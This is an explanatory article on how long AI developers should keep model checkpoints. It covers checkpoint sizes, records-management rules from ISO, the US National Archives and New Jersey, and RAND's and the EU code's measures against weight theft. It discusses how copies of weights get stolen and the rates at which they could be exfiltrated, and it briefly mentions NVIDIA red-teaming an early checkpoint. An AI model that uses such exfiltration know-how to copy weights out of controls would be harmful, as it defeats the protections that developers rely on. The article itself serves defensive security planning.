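# Retention schedules for frontier AI model checkpoints

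## What model checkpoints are and why developers keep them

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's state, made during or after training. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, save checkpoints throughout a training run, which may last for months and can produce a thousand or more. A few become products. Many of the others serve their original purpose for only a few hours, until a newer checkpoint takes over, but each is still a working model that someone could steal.

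A retention schedule is a written list of classes of material that specifies how long each class is kept and what happens to it afterwards. For checkpoints, it would specify which ones a developer keeps, why and for how long, and who destroys the copies when that period ends.

### Weights, training states and copies

A large language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The function turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern of steps, and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The pattern of steps is the model's architecture. The adjustable numbers are its weights, also called parameters, so a one-trillion-parameter model has roughly a trillion weights. They start out random. Training feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that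 would have reduced that error, repeating the process hundreds of thousands of times. Anyone who has the trained weights and knows the architecture can run the model.

The optimizer is the procedure that calculates each change to the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, uses information from earlier training steps as well as the latest one. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient (how steeply, and in which direction, the error changes as that weight changes) and another of the gradient's square. These averages are useful only for continuing training. Without them, training can resume with large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on efficient checkpointing.

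Some checkpoints hold only the model's weights, while others hold a full training state, which adds the optimizer's data so that training can resume from it. A full training state usually contains some bookkeeping too. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models in full. Besides the large arrays of numbers, it includes the step count, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator, all of which take up almost no space.

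A copy is one stored instance of a checkpoint. A checkpoint may have many copies, and deleting one does not delete the checkpoint.

### How large a checkpoint is

Computers can store a number more precisely by using more bytes. Large training runs commonly mix two levels of precision. They do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit weights, at two bytes each, because this is fast, and they keep a 32-bit master copy, at four bytes each, so that very small corrections are not lost to rounding. Adam's two averages take another four bytes each per parameter. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, uses this count, and for a model with *P* parameters it gives a full training state of (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) × *P* = 14*P* bytes. For a model with one trillion parameters, and counting a terabyte (TB) as a trillion bytes, the 16-bit weights take 2 TB, the master copy 4 TB and Adam's averages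 8 TB, for a total of 14 TB.

| Part of the full training state | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit working weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The 14-byte estimate can be checked against BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters trained in 2022. At 14 bytes per parameter, its full training state should take up 2.46 TB. BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, posted the state from step 95,000 in a public repository, *bloom-optimizer-states*. The repository takes up 2.51 TB, or about 14.3 bytes per parameter, which is within about 2 percent of the prediction. BigScience's project page gives lower figures, 329 GB for the weights alone and 2.3 TB for the full training state,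 but these also fit if the team was using binary units, in which a gigabyte is about 7 percent larger and a terabyte about 10 percent larger.

Fourteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and the actual figure varies with the software. Tao and colleagues save only 12 bytes per parameter because their system rebuilds the 16-bit weights from the master copy on loading, so a checkpoint of their 166.7-billion-parameter model takes up about 2.0 TB. *ZeRO* (2019), an influential early version of the accounting, gives 16 bytes because it measures memory during training, which includes two bytes for gradients that the checkpoint count leaves out. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs performance benchmarks, puts a one-trillion-parameter checkpoint at 15 TB, but a summary table in its *Benchmark Suite Results* lists 18 TB for the same scale. For planning, 14 TB is a reasonable estimate at that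 scale, though a developer buying disks should measure the size of its own checkpoints.

An intruder who wants to run a stolen model needs only the 2 TB of working weights in the first row, not the other 12 TB. A developer who strips the optimizer's data out of old checkpoints therefore saves six sevenths of the storage but keeps the part most worth stealing. Stripping does offer some limited protection, because without the optimizer's data a thief can't smoothly resume the training run where it stopped.

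### From the first save to the released model

Copies of a model arise in at least five ways: periodic saves during training, snapshots for evaluation, fine-tuned variants, compressed versions for serving, and copies researchers make for their own work. Some of these are new checkpoints and others are copies of an existing one, but an intruder could run almost any of them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the training of a language model of about 120 billion parameters from start to finish, including most of these kinds of copy. NVIDIA gives the finished weights away, so theft is hardly a concern, but the files accumulate much as they would for a secret model.

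Developers save checkpoints periodically because hardware fails. The processors in a large training run work in lockstep, so one broken component can stop all of them, and without a recent save the developer would have to start again. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 processors had 419 failures in 54 days, according to a count cited by MLCommons. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a smaller run on 504 processors that stopped abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, or about once every 56 hours.

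Developers decide how often to save by weighing the time spent writing files against the work lost in a crash. The standard formula for the best interval is √(2*δM*), where *δ* is the time one save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. With a save of 30 seconds and a failure every 56 hours, the best interval is a little under an hour. Actual runs come close to this. The Ling Team (2025), in *Every Activation Boosted*, saved its trillion-parameter model every 48 minutes, or 30 times a day. At 14 bytes per parameter, that produces about 420 TB of new files daily. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, surveyed 40 large production runs using records from the storage systems of his employer, VAST Data. The runs had written more than 85,000 checkpoints, an average of over 2,100 each. He also inferred that developers write many saves to the training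 machines' own disks first and copy only some of them to shared storage, so a single save may exist in two places from the start.

NVIDIA saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, or about every 25 billion tokens, for a total of roughly 1,000 checkpoints over a run of 25 trillion tokens. Besides crash recovery, the team used them to measure the model's performance during training. Individual checkpoints give noisy test results, so the team averaged the weights of recent ones, over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens, and tested the averages on 12 benchmarks. The best average beat the latest single checkpoint by 2 to 4 points for most of the run. NVIDIA estimates that this method could let a developer skip separate test runs that would take about 16 percent of the pre-training computation.

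Every such average is a new model. NVIDIA based all later stages on an average spanning 500 billion tokens, or about twenty checkpoints at that spacing. A rule that kept only the last two or three checkpoints would have deleted most of them. At 19 trillion tokens, the team also branched off a version of the model, switched it to higher numerical precision, and trained it for another 1.6 trillion tokens. The team found no gain on the tests and went back to the original recipe. An abandoned branch like this one can leave behind its own checkpoints.

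The base model then went through further training on very long documents, two rounds of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), three of reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good results) and a final repair stage. Other projects follow a similar sequence. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces the release of checkpoints from six stages of one model, and Ai2, in *Olmo 3* (2025), publishes intermediate checkpoints for every stage of development. Checkpoints from earlier stages can stay useful after later stages are complete. NVIDIA, for example, attacked an early checkpoint that had been through only supervised fine-tuning to collect difficult prompts for safety training.

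NVIDIA's last step was to compress the model through quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs faster and on less hardware. It released an 8-bit version and a mostly 4-bit version alongside the 16-bit original. The 4-bit version kept 99.8 percent of the original's accuracy, at the median across benchmarks. NVIDIA targeted an average of 4.75 bits per weight for the layers it was adjusting, and a trillion-parameter model stored entirely at that precision would take up about 0.6 TB instead of 2 TB. This is awkward for security because the copy that is easiest to steal is nearly as capable as the full one, and a company with many customers loads that copy onto many machines.

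Researchers' own copies are the hardest to count because they are made more out of habit than according to a plan. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model trained on a budget capped at 5,000 dollars. During training, a second machine fetched the newest checkpoint about every two hours, and a separate process archived one to a local disk every 10,000 steps. The team also converted intermediate checkpoints to another file format to evaluate them, so one checkpoint could exist in three places and two formats. Researchers also use copies to train new variants, which produces more checkpoints. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a team downloaded a public checkpoint of Ai2's OLMo 2, including the optimizer's data, and trained its own variant through the remaining stages, saving new checkpoints every 200 to 1,000 steps. Both projects are open, but there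 is little reason to think that researchers inside a closed company, with faster disks and more colleagues, make fewer copies.

### The risks of deleting and of keeping

A developer who deletes the last copy of a checkpoint may never get it back. The developer could in principle train the model again, but this would take all the original computing power, data and algorithmic know-how, according to a study of model-weight security by the American research organization RAND (2024). The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Retraining also might not produce the same weights. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, treats two consecutive jobs of 20,000 steps as generally not equivalent to one of 40,000, because a restart can reconstruct the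 optimizer, the random sampling and the position in the data differently. The model in that paper was much smaller, but large training runs depend on the same three things.

How much a lost checkpoint matters depends on what the developer wanted it for. If the previous checkpoint survives as a full training state, the team can retrain from there and will probably get a model close enough to continue with. An approximate copy is less useful to an investigator who needs the exact model that behaved strangely on a particular day. Developers also cannot always predict which checkpoints will be valuable. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, credits 22 of its findings to re-examining old checkpoints and logs, without any new training runs. Its storage advice nonetheless includes a setting that limits a run to two saved checkpoints at a time.

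The risk of keeping a checkpoint is theft. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and the study put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The developer cannot recall the stolen file, and once the model runs on the thief's machines, the developer cannot monitor requests, block them or close an account. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

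An old checkpoint is often less capable than the finished model, but it may be no less dangerous if stolen or leaked, because developers add much of a model's safety training late. In Nemotron 3 Super, the examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests appear in supervised fine-tuning, which follows pre-training. A base checkpoint from before that stage has most of the finished model's knowledge but little of its tendency to refuse such requests.

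In practice, a software setting determines which checkpoints are kept. *RetainZ* (2026), a paper on checkpoint storage, describes the "latest-K" rule, which keeps the *K* most recent checkpoints and makes the oldest eligible for deletion once a new one is safely on disk. Engineers can exempt some checkpoints as milestones to be kept long term. *K* may change from one run to the next, as it did in the speech-recognition project. The rule works well for keeping disks from filling up, but it sets no end date for milestones and does not cover copies that people have moved to other machines.

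## How a retention schedule works, and whether a checkpoint is a record

Records managers have long had to decide what to keep, for how long and on whose authority. Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explain how they do it. *Information and documentation* (2016), usually called ISO 15489-1, defines the basic concepts. It applies to records of any structure or form, so its scope does not exclude a 2 TB file of model weights. *Functional requirements for disposition of records* (2024), or ISO/TS 7538, covers disposition, which means carrying out a decision to keep, transfer or destroy a record.

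### From appraisal to review

The process starts with appraisal, which ISO defines as evaluating an organization's activities to determine which records it needs to create and how long it needs to keep them. Appraisal begins with the work rather than the files, so a team that starts by asking what it can delete from a full disk has skipped this step. A developer would ask what the training team uses saved states for, what a safety team might have to prove a year later, what the law requires, and what a thief could do with each file.

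Classification then sorts the material into categories by fixed rules. Records managers use a business classification scheme, which links records to the context in which they were created. Context matters for checkpoints because the files look alike. A checkpoint saved in case of a crash may have the same format, the same size and nearly the same name as the exact version that a team tested for dangerous capabilities, so only a note of why each one exists can distinguish them. The latest-K rule, which keeps the most recent few checkpoints, sorts them only by age and ignores why they were saved.

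A retention schedule is one kind of disposition authority, a document that permits particular actions for particular records. ISO's 2024 specification makes top management accountable for disposition, but executives do not have to approve every deletion, and the level of approval depends on the material. A general policy can authorize the disposition of ephemeral records, and the person who created them can carry it out. For core operational records, the organization must document the decision in detail and get approval from someone who can confirm that no operational, legal or audit need remains. Applied to checkpoints, this approach could let software delete crash-recovery saves under a standing policy, while a named person would have to approve destroying the last copy of a released model. Public bodies may need an outside archive authority to approve their schedules, but private organizations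 can write their own.

Each class also needs a trigger, an event that starts the retention period or sets off the final action. The choice of trigger can matter more than the number of years. The US National Archives, which approves federal agencies' schedules, sets a five-year period for several kinds of technology records. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.1, General Technology Management Records* (2024), the five years for infrastructure project records begin when the project ends, but for system development records they begin when the agency replaces or terminates the system. If a system takes a year to build and runs for ten, the agency keeps its earliest development records for sixteen years.

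"Ninety days" would be just as ambiguous for a checkpoint, since the period could start when the checkpoint is saved, when training ends or when the company withdraws the model. The trigger also has to be an event that somebody will notice. If nobody ever declares a research project finished, the period never starts and the company keeps the checkpoint indefinitely.

The retention period comes from the appraisal, and ISO requires organizations to justify it. If several authorities cover the same records, the organization must keep them until the longest period ends. This rule protects evidence, but it is expensive to apply to weights. For example, a checkpoint covered by a seven-day rule for crash recovery and a one-year rule for evaluation must be kept for a year. Any further purpose can extend that period but not shorten it.

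A developer can limit the damage by checking whether both rules apply. The US Department of Defense's *Information Technology Planning for Electronic Records Management* (2023), a manual for people who buy and build the department's computer systems, requires planners to look for and resolve cases where two schedule items seem to cover the same data. The developer may also be able to destroy duplicates on the shorter timetable, because the longest-period rule is about preserving the record, and one well-protected copy would arguably satisfy it.

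When the retention period ends, someone checks that disposition is permissible, carries it out and documents it. The check is meant to catch obstacles such as a legal hold, which suspends destruction. The 2016 ISO standard defines destruction as eliminating a record "beyond any possible reconstruction". An authority can also require transfer to another organization or permanent retention.

Schedules go out of date, so ISO tells organizations to review them regularly. New laws, lawsuits, reorganizations and shifts in public expectations can justify a revision. The organization must keep the superseded versions. If a developer deletes a checkpoint in March under a 90-day rule and lengthens the rule to a year in June, the old version shows that the March deletion followed the rules of the time. The organization also has to decide whether the new period covers old material. At the Department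 of Defense, records managers advise on this when a period gets shorter, and the department's systems must be able to update the affected records in bulk.

A retention schedule is easier to apply if software does the routine work. ISO uses the term "disposition by design" for building the rules into a system from the first stages of its development. A training system could attach a class, an owner and an end date to each checkpoint as it writes the file. Adding them afterwards would be tedious, since a single run can produce a thousand checkpoints or more.

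### One entry, field by field

ISO lists nine things that a schedule entry typically defines. The table below fills them in from an ordinary entry, item 011 of the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.1* (2019). The General Records Schedules cover records common to many federal agencies, and this item covers records produced while an agency develops a computer system.

| Field | Entry for system development records |
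|---|---|
| Records covered | Project plans, feasibility studies, cost analyses, test plans and similar papers, up to the handover to production, but not the system's data or content |
| Status | Temporary |
| Legal reference | Disposition authority DAA-GRS-2013-0005-0007 |
| Other authorities | A separate item for technical documentation of systems that hold permanent records; a separate schedule for contract records |
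| Trigger | A new version replaces the system, or the agency terminates it, stops funding it or no longer needs it |
| Retention period | Five years, or longer if business use requires it |
| Action | Destroy |
| Due diligence | Not stated |
| Roles and responsibilities | Not stated |

The last two fields are empty, presumably because one schedule serves many agencies with different staff. A single company doesn't have that reason to leave them empty, since its schedule can name the role that checks for remaining needs and the role that destroys the files.

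The extension for business use is also a concern. It does little harm when applied to old project plans, but in a schedule for weights it would let anyone with a vague research idea keep a copy indefinitely. A developer could require a new end date and a named approver for each extension.

Some organizations use fewer fields. Staffordshire County Council's *Understanding Retention and Disposal Schedules* describes a schedule with six columns: the business activity, its scope, the trigger, the period, the action, and the legal or business reason for keeping the records.

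### Evidence, software or working file

ISO defines a record as information that an organization creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, in the course of business or to meet legal obligations. Weights that cost millions of dollars to produce are plainly an asset. It is less clear whether they are evidence, which ISO defines as complete and unaltered documentation of a transaction, produced in the normal course of business and not necessarily meant for a court.

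The final weights of a released model are good evidence of what the company released. The exact checkpoint used in a published safety test is evidence of what the company tested, and no description can fully replace it. A checkpoint saved during an uneventful stretch of training shows that the run had reached a certain step, but a log entry would show that just as well.

Whether a checkpoint is a record depends largely on how the developer treats it, because ISO holds that an organization can manage any set of information as a record. To serve as authoritative evidence, a record has to be authentic (provably what it is said to be, from the stated source and time), reliable, unaltered and useable. A checkpoint can meet these conditions only if it comes with metadata showing which run produced it, when, for what purpose, and what has happened to it since. To be useable, it also needs the code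 that defines the architecture and software that can still load the file. A checkpoint labelled only "final_v2_new", whose creator has left the company, is evidence of almost nothing, although it is still valuable to a thief.

Classifying model weights as software gives a developer little basis for arguing that they aren't records. The National Archives generally doesn't treat software as a record, but it makes exceptions if an agency created the software, paid a contractor to create it, or modified a commercial product so heavily that the code is unique. A company that trains its own model is in the same position as an agency that wrote its own program.

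The usual reason for keeping software also applies poorly to weights. Agencies need old programs to open old files, so the National Archives lets them delete certain in-house programs once the related database is gone. People keep a checkpoint for what it contains, and it is rarely needed to read other records.

Most checkpoints are more plausibly working files. The Department of Defense has a useful category for these, "potential records", which are data that may turn out to be records. They get a default deletion date. In the department's sample plans, the limit is six months after the last change for chat threads and draft travel data, and seven years for working drafts. If any of this data proves to have lasting value, staff assign it to a schedule item, which overrides the default.

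The latest-K rule works in nearly the same way, but it sets no end date for keeping its milestones, whereas the Department of Defense moves its exceptions to another rule with its own retention period.

The department's plans also contain rows for material that is not a record, such as reference copies. A developer could likewise schedule every checkpoint without first deciding which ones are records. The distinction would still affect who must approve a deletion and how much documentation it needs.

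### The National Archives memo and mid-training checkpoints

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* is the most direct official guidance on whether a checkpoint is a record. William Fischer, the acting Chief Records Officer for the US government, sent it to federal records officers on August 21, 2026, as memo AC 11.2026. Its list of likely federal records includes "algorithms, models, or code related to AI use written by or for the agency". Commercial products such as Gemini and ChatGPT are likely not records unless an agency, or a contractor acting for it, has significantly modified them.

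The word "likely" is there because the answer depends on circumstances. The Federal Records Act covers information that an agency has made or received and that it preserves or ought to preserve. The National Archives therefore looks at whether the agency used the material in official business, relied on it for a decision, circulated it or built it into its systems. In one of its examples, a log of employees' AI use isn't a record merely because the AI system stores it, but it becomes one if the security department captures it for an investigation. By the same reasoning, a checkpoint could be a working file for weeks and become a record when a team bases a decision on it.

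An agency may destroy a federal record only under an approved schedule, and it is unclear which schedule covers a trained model. The National Archives assigns in-house AI software, including algorithms, to the item that ties how long a program is kept to how long its database is kept. But that item covers only programs used solely to run or maintain a database already approved for disposal, and many models have other uses. Training datasets have no general schedule yet, though the National Archives is considering one.

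The Department of Defense treats records without an approved schedule as permanent until the National Archives approves one, which can take several years. An agency that trained its own model and followed this practice could end up keeping a large store of weights only because no approved schedule allowed it to destroy them.

The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) lets agencies dispose of transitory records, which they need only briefly, generally for less than 180 days, and intermediary records, which go into making a later record. In the memo, the National Archives summarizes the intermediary rule generously, saying that an agency can destroy the record once the subsequent one exists. That seems to describe a mid-training checkpoint well, since a checkpoint loses most of its value when the next one is safely on disk.

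The schedule itself is stricter. To count as intermediary, a record must exist for the "sole purpose" of creating a later one, and the agency must not need it to meet legal or fiscal obligations or as evidence of decision-making. Even then, the National Archives allows the agency to destroy it only after the final record has been created or updated and business use has ended.

An ordinary crash-recovery save fails this test because, unless a crash occurs, training continues from the machines' memory and never reads the file. The save therefore contributes nothing to the next checkpoint. The item for transitory records suits it better. Under that item, the National Archives lets an agency destroy records "according to an agency predetermined time period or business rule". A latest-K setting is such a rule once someone has written it down and approved it. The Department of Energy's *General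 Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022) also requires staff to destroy transitory records by the time they are 180 days old. A developer could use a similar limit, probably a much shorter one, to catch saves that the software failed to delete.

The checkpoints that NVIDIA averaged while training Nemotron 3 Super come closer to being intermediary records, because the averaged model could not exist without them. But NVIDIA also used them for crash recovery and to measure performance, so they fit the words "sole purpose" poorly. It is also unclear when an agency could delete such checkpoints. If the final record is the finished model, the agency would have to keep every input until the end of training, and a thousand full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would take up 14,000 TB. If each new average counts as an update of the final record, the agency could delete the inputs much sooner.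 The schedule's wording allows for updates, so the second reading is defensible, but the National Archives wrote the rule with more ordinary files in mind.

The rule does not fit a checkpoint that is evidence of a decision. For example, the checkpoints from NVIDIA's abandoned higher-precision branch document the choice to go back to the original recipe. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) classifies a recording of a meeting as intermediary once the agency has transcribed it in full, but excludes an early version of a document if that version contains information about decision-making that the final one lacks.

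For a checkpoint, the closest thing to a transcript is an evaluation report. The report can replace the checkpoint if people only need benchmark scores, but it is a poor substitute if an investigator later wants to try something the original testers did not think of. Later checkpoints won't help much either, because further training has changed the weights.

The memo binds federal agencies, not private developers, and Fischer limits it to the Federal Records Act, leaving aside AI governance and security. It could still cover a company that trains a model for an agency under contract, because the National Archives counts software that a contractor creates on an agency's behalf. Other developers can use the memo's categories voluntarily.

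### New Jersey's guidelines for AI systems

State officials in New Jersey have written something closer to a retention schedule for AI. The New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services' *Guidelines for Developing Retention and Disposition Policies for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Systems* (2025) are meant for state and local agencies, which remain free to adapt the sample periods with the state's approval. The Division proposes four classes:

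- governance records, such as technical specifications, budgets and contracts
- data, including source data, prompts, outputs and logs
- performance records, such as test results and audits
- monitoring and management records, such as incident responses and change files

Agencies also rate each system as low, moderate or high in sensitivity, based on how much it could affect people. A tool that drafts routine letters for employees to check is low, and one that decides applications for medical benefits is high. In the simplest version of the schedule, one retention period covers all four classes.

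| Sensitivity | How long the agency keeps the records | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Until business use ceases | Destroy |
| Moderate | 1 year after it shuts down or replaces the system | Destroy |
| High | 7 years after it shuts down or replaces the system | Destroy |

The New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services also gives a more detailed version with separate periods for each type of record. Many entries repeat the pattern above, but some set the same period regardless of a system's sensitivity. Agencies keep contract terms for seven years after the contract ends, whatever the system does. They keep responses to breaches and harmful incidents for seven years after decommissioning, and they permanently keep records of what they have destroyed.

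Neither version has an entry for trained models or their weights. The closest entries cover documentation of system design and development, which includes model training, and files that document changes to language models. The most likely reason for the omission is that the Division expects agencies to license language models from vendors, so they would seldom hold any weights. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that New Jersey does not regard weights as records.

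A developer should not add weights as a fifth class with the same periods. New Jersey keeps records of high-sensitivity systems longest, which makes sense because those systems are the most likely to need investigating. But the most capable models are also the most harmful if stolen, so the reasons to keep a model's weights and the reasons to destroy them both get stronger as the model becomes more capable. It is reasonable to keep the test reports on such a model for seven years, but that is a long time to protect the model itself from theft.

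Advice on databases from the New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services applies better to checkpoints, which are much like dated snapshots of a database. Agencies can rarely track the retention of individual entries, so the Division expects retention periods to apply to a whole database or to dated snapshots of it.

The Division also distinguishes two kinds of permission to destroy records. For reports and other separate items, an agency requests approval for the specific records whose retention periods have ended. For databases and other bulk data that change often, the agency can get standing permission, renewable every six months or year. A developer that saves thirty checkpoints a day would need standing permission for its routine saves, and could still require an individual request for any checkpoint it had released or used in a safety test.

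## Limiting and recording the copies of model weights

When a checkpoint's retention period ends, staff must delete every copy of it. For a checkpoint with a ninety-day limit, this could mean deleting the file on the training cluster, a duplicate that a researcher moved to another server, a version that the evaluation team converted to a different format, and any backups of these. If nobody knows about the researcher's duplicate, the company will record the checkpoint as destroyed while a working copy still exists. To prevent this, a developer needs a copy register, an inventory that lists the location, owner, class and end date of every copy of every checkpoint.

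The register has to be close to complete, because a thief needs only one copy. If staff have an independent 2 percent chance of overlooking each copy when deleting a checkpoint, the chance that at least one of 20 copies survives is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. With five copies, it is about 10 percent. Real mistakes would be less independent, since a person who forgets a server forgets everything on it, but having fewer copies still makes a schedule easier to carry out. It also reduces copy-days (copies multiplied by the days each is held), a rough measure of exposure to theft.

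### How a spare copy defeats strong security

RAND's 2024 study of model-weight security lists 38 ways to steal weights. One is to look for a copy that is less well defended than the main one. Someone may have made that copy on purpose, as a backup or for a research team, without the security team knowing about it or protecting it properly. The study also describes copies that survive by accident, such as checkpoints left over from training and copies a researcher meant to be temporary.

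RAND's examples of stolen or leaked copies come from outside AI. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held copies of records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment. A Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen. None of these incidents required breaking into the main system. The risk to leftover checkpoints is therefore an inference from how other sensitive data has leaked, though a fairly safe one.

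RAND warns that an attacker can still steal a model with otherwise comprehensive security if a less secure copy exists, because different kinds of attack are often independent routes to the weights. A developer with hundreds of checkpoints is therefore only as secure as the least protected copy of any model worth stealing.

### RAND's measures, level by level

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each level's benchmark list of measures includes all those from the levels below. The lists are a guide for security teams rather than a compliance standard.

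At SL1, few controls stop copies of the weights from spreading. The developer stores the weights mostly with an ordinary cloud provider and logs which account opened them and when. It trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company devices, which can include laptops.

SL2 is meant to stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. It requires the developer to keep weights only on servers with access control and encryption, not on laptops or other local devices. RAND accepts that the company network may still contain untracked copies, for instance because researchers moved weights to a separate server to use them. The same storage rules apply to those copies. The developer can enforce the rules by preventing anyone from making a copy that breaks them or by regularly searching the network for such copies, though the study doesn't define "regularly". The study calls it critical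 to centralize all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this.

SL3 covers insiders, whom SL2 leaves out even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Under SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps with separate copies for training, research and production, and staff cannot make more copies without authorization. Each round of copying, for example to set up a new data center, needs approval for a fixed number of copies from several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. The developer monitors and records the copying, and no more than 20 people can make copies. A log of these approvals would be a good start on a copy register, but it would omit copies made before the rule took effect.

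Anyone who can read the weights can copy them, so at SL3 even authorized users lose direct read access and work through restricted interfaces. Through one such interface, they can run any code on a secure server, but only a limited amount of data can leave it. RAND gives 400 KB an hour as an example, and at that rate the 2 TB of working weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about 570 years to extract.

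Another of the study's examples is much looser. Each approved researcher gets 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit of, say, 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all of them could take out 50 GB a month, enough to extract a 0.6 TB compressed version of the same model in a year. That is far above the yearly total of 1 percent of the weights that RAND suggests elsewhere in the same passage. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief will take 4-bit weights and to leave a wide safety margin, so a developer using quotas would need smaller quotas or fewer users.

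SL3 is a burden on researchers. Much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) needs full access to the weights, so it can't work through any of the approved interfaces. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

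At SL4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups, the developer keeps weights only in protected setups physically separate from the outside world. Hardware limits the total output of all their connections to, for example, 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to leave, so making one at another site would require a deliberate exception, which would be easy to record. The developer can still have several protected setups, each with its own copy, and RAND sets no maximum number.

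SL5, the strictest level, allows weights to be stored in two ways. One is on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 GB of data can leave each month, on devices that can each hold at most 1% of the full weights. The other is in a tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and considered SL5 unachievable at the time. Serving a model to customers would take many of these devices, and RAND left open whether one should be able to copy weights to another. SL5 could therefore involve many copies, though each would be very hard to steal.

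### The missing end date

None of the five levels limits how long a developer may keep a copy of the weights. The summary tables for SL2 to SL5 restrict where copies are stored, who can access them and how they move, but neither the tables nor the detailed appendix sets a retention period. The appendix also has no rule for deleting weights the developer no longer needs. A developer could keep every checkpoint it had trained in three well-guarded locations and still satisfy the SL3 storage measures.

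RAND does not require companies to delete old checkpoints, which is odd because it applies time limits and disposal rules to other things. At SL3, nobody has persistent access to the weights, and staff have to renew their permissions periodically. At SL2, employees shred work-related printouts. RAND also warns that attackers can recover data from storage devices that a company throws away without wiping or destroying them.

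RAND probably leaves out deletion because it was studying how to protect weights that a developer has decided to keep. Deletion would still fit its approach well, since the main theme of SL3 is aggressively reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an attacker could target), and deleting an unneeded checkpoint does this more cheaply than guarding it.

SL3 also includes the measures in SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. A developer at SL3 would have to follow any disposal rules in that standard. But the standard covers sensitive information in general, and RAND doesn't explain how to apply it to checkpoints, so the developer would still have to decide when to dispose of a checkpoint.

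### The EU code and other guidance

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a copy register. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the objective of "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". Companies that sign the code are to meet it by keeping a secure internal registry of all the devices and locations where they store parameters (weights). A company can use a different measure that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the choice in its report to the EU's AI Office.

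A registry of locations also records less than a registry of copies would. It could list a storage cluster holding a thousand checkpoints as a single entry, which would be enough for a security team to know what to guard but not to work out which checkpoints to delete. The objective mentions all copies, so a careful company would list them individually, but a less careful one could argue that a list of clusters is enough.

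Two other measures in the Future of Life Institute's text help prevent stray copies. Companies set up alerts for any copying of weights to devices outside their control. They also decrypt weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, which should keep unencrypted working copies off disks.

Signatories maintain their security measures until they have made the weights public or securely deleted them. Companies therefore have a reason to delete weights, since doing so ends their duty to protect the model, but the code does not require it. The code sets retention periods for documents, such as ten years for certain descriptions of a model and its evaluations, but not for weights.

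The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, and it compares each version of a model separately. An early checkpoint could therefore be exempt while the finished model is not, and old checkpoints could become exempt as public models improve. This is reasonable for security, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one anyone can download for free. A developer should still keep exempt checkpoints in its register, because someone will have to check that they are less capable, and they may be subject to other duties.

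The table compares the measures that deal specifically with weights.

| Guidance | Inventory of copies | Limit on number | Limit on time | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL2 | Search for copies that break the rules, or prevent them | Limited number of systems, no figure | None | None for weights |
| RAND, SL3 | Record of each authorized copy | Few locations; a fixed number per approval | None | None for weights |
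| RAND, SL4 and SL5 | As SL3 | No maximum; isolated storage | None | None for weights |
| EU code | Registry of devices and locations | None | None; protection lasts until deletion or public release | Ends the duty to protect, but never required |

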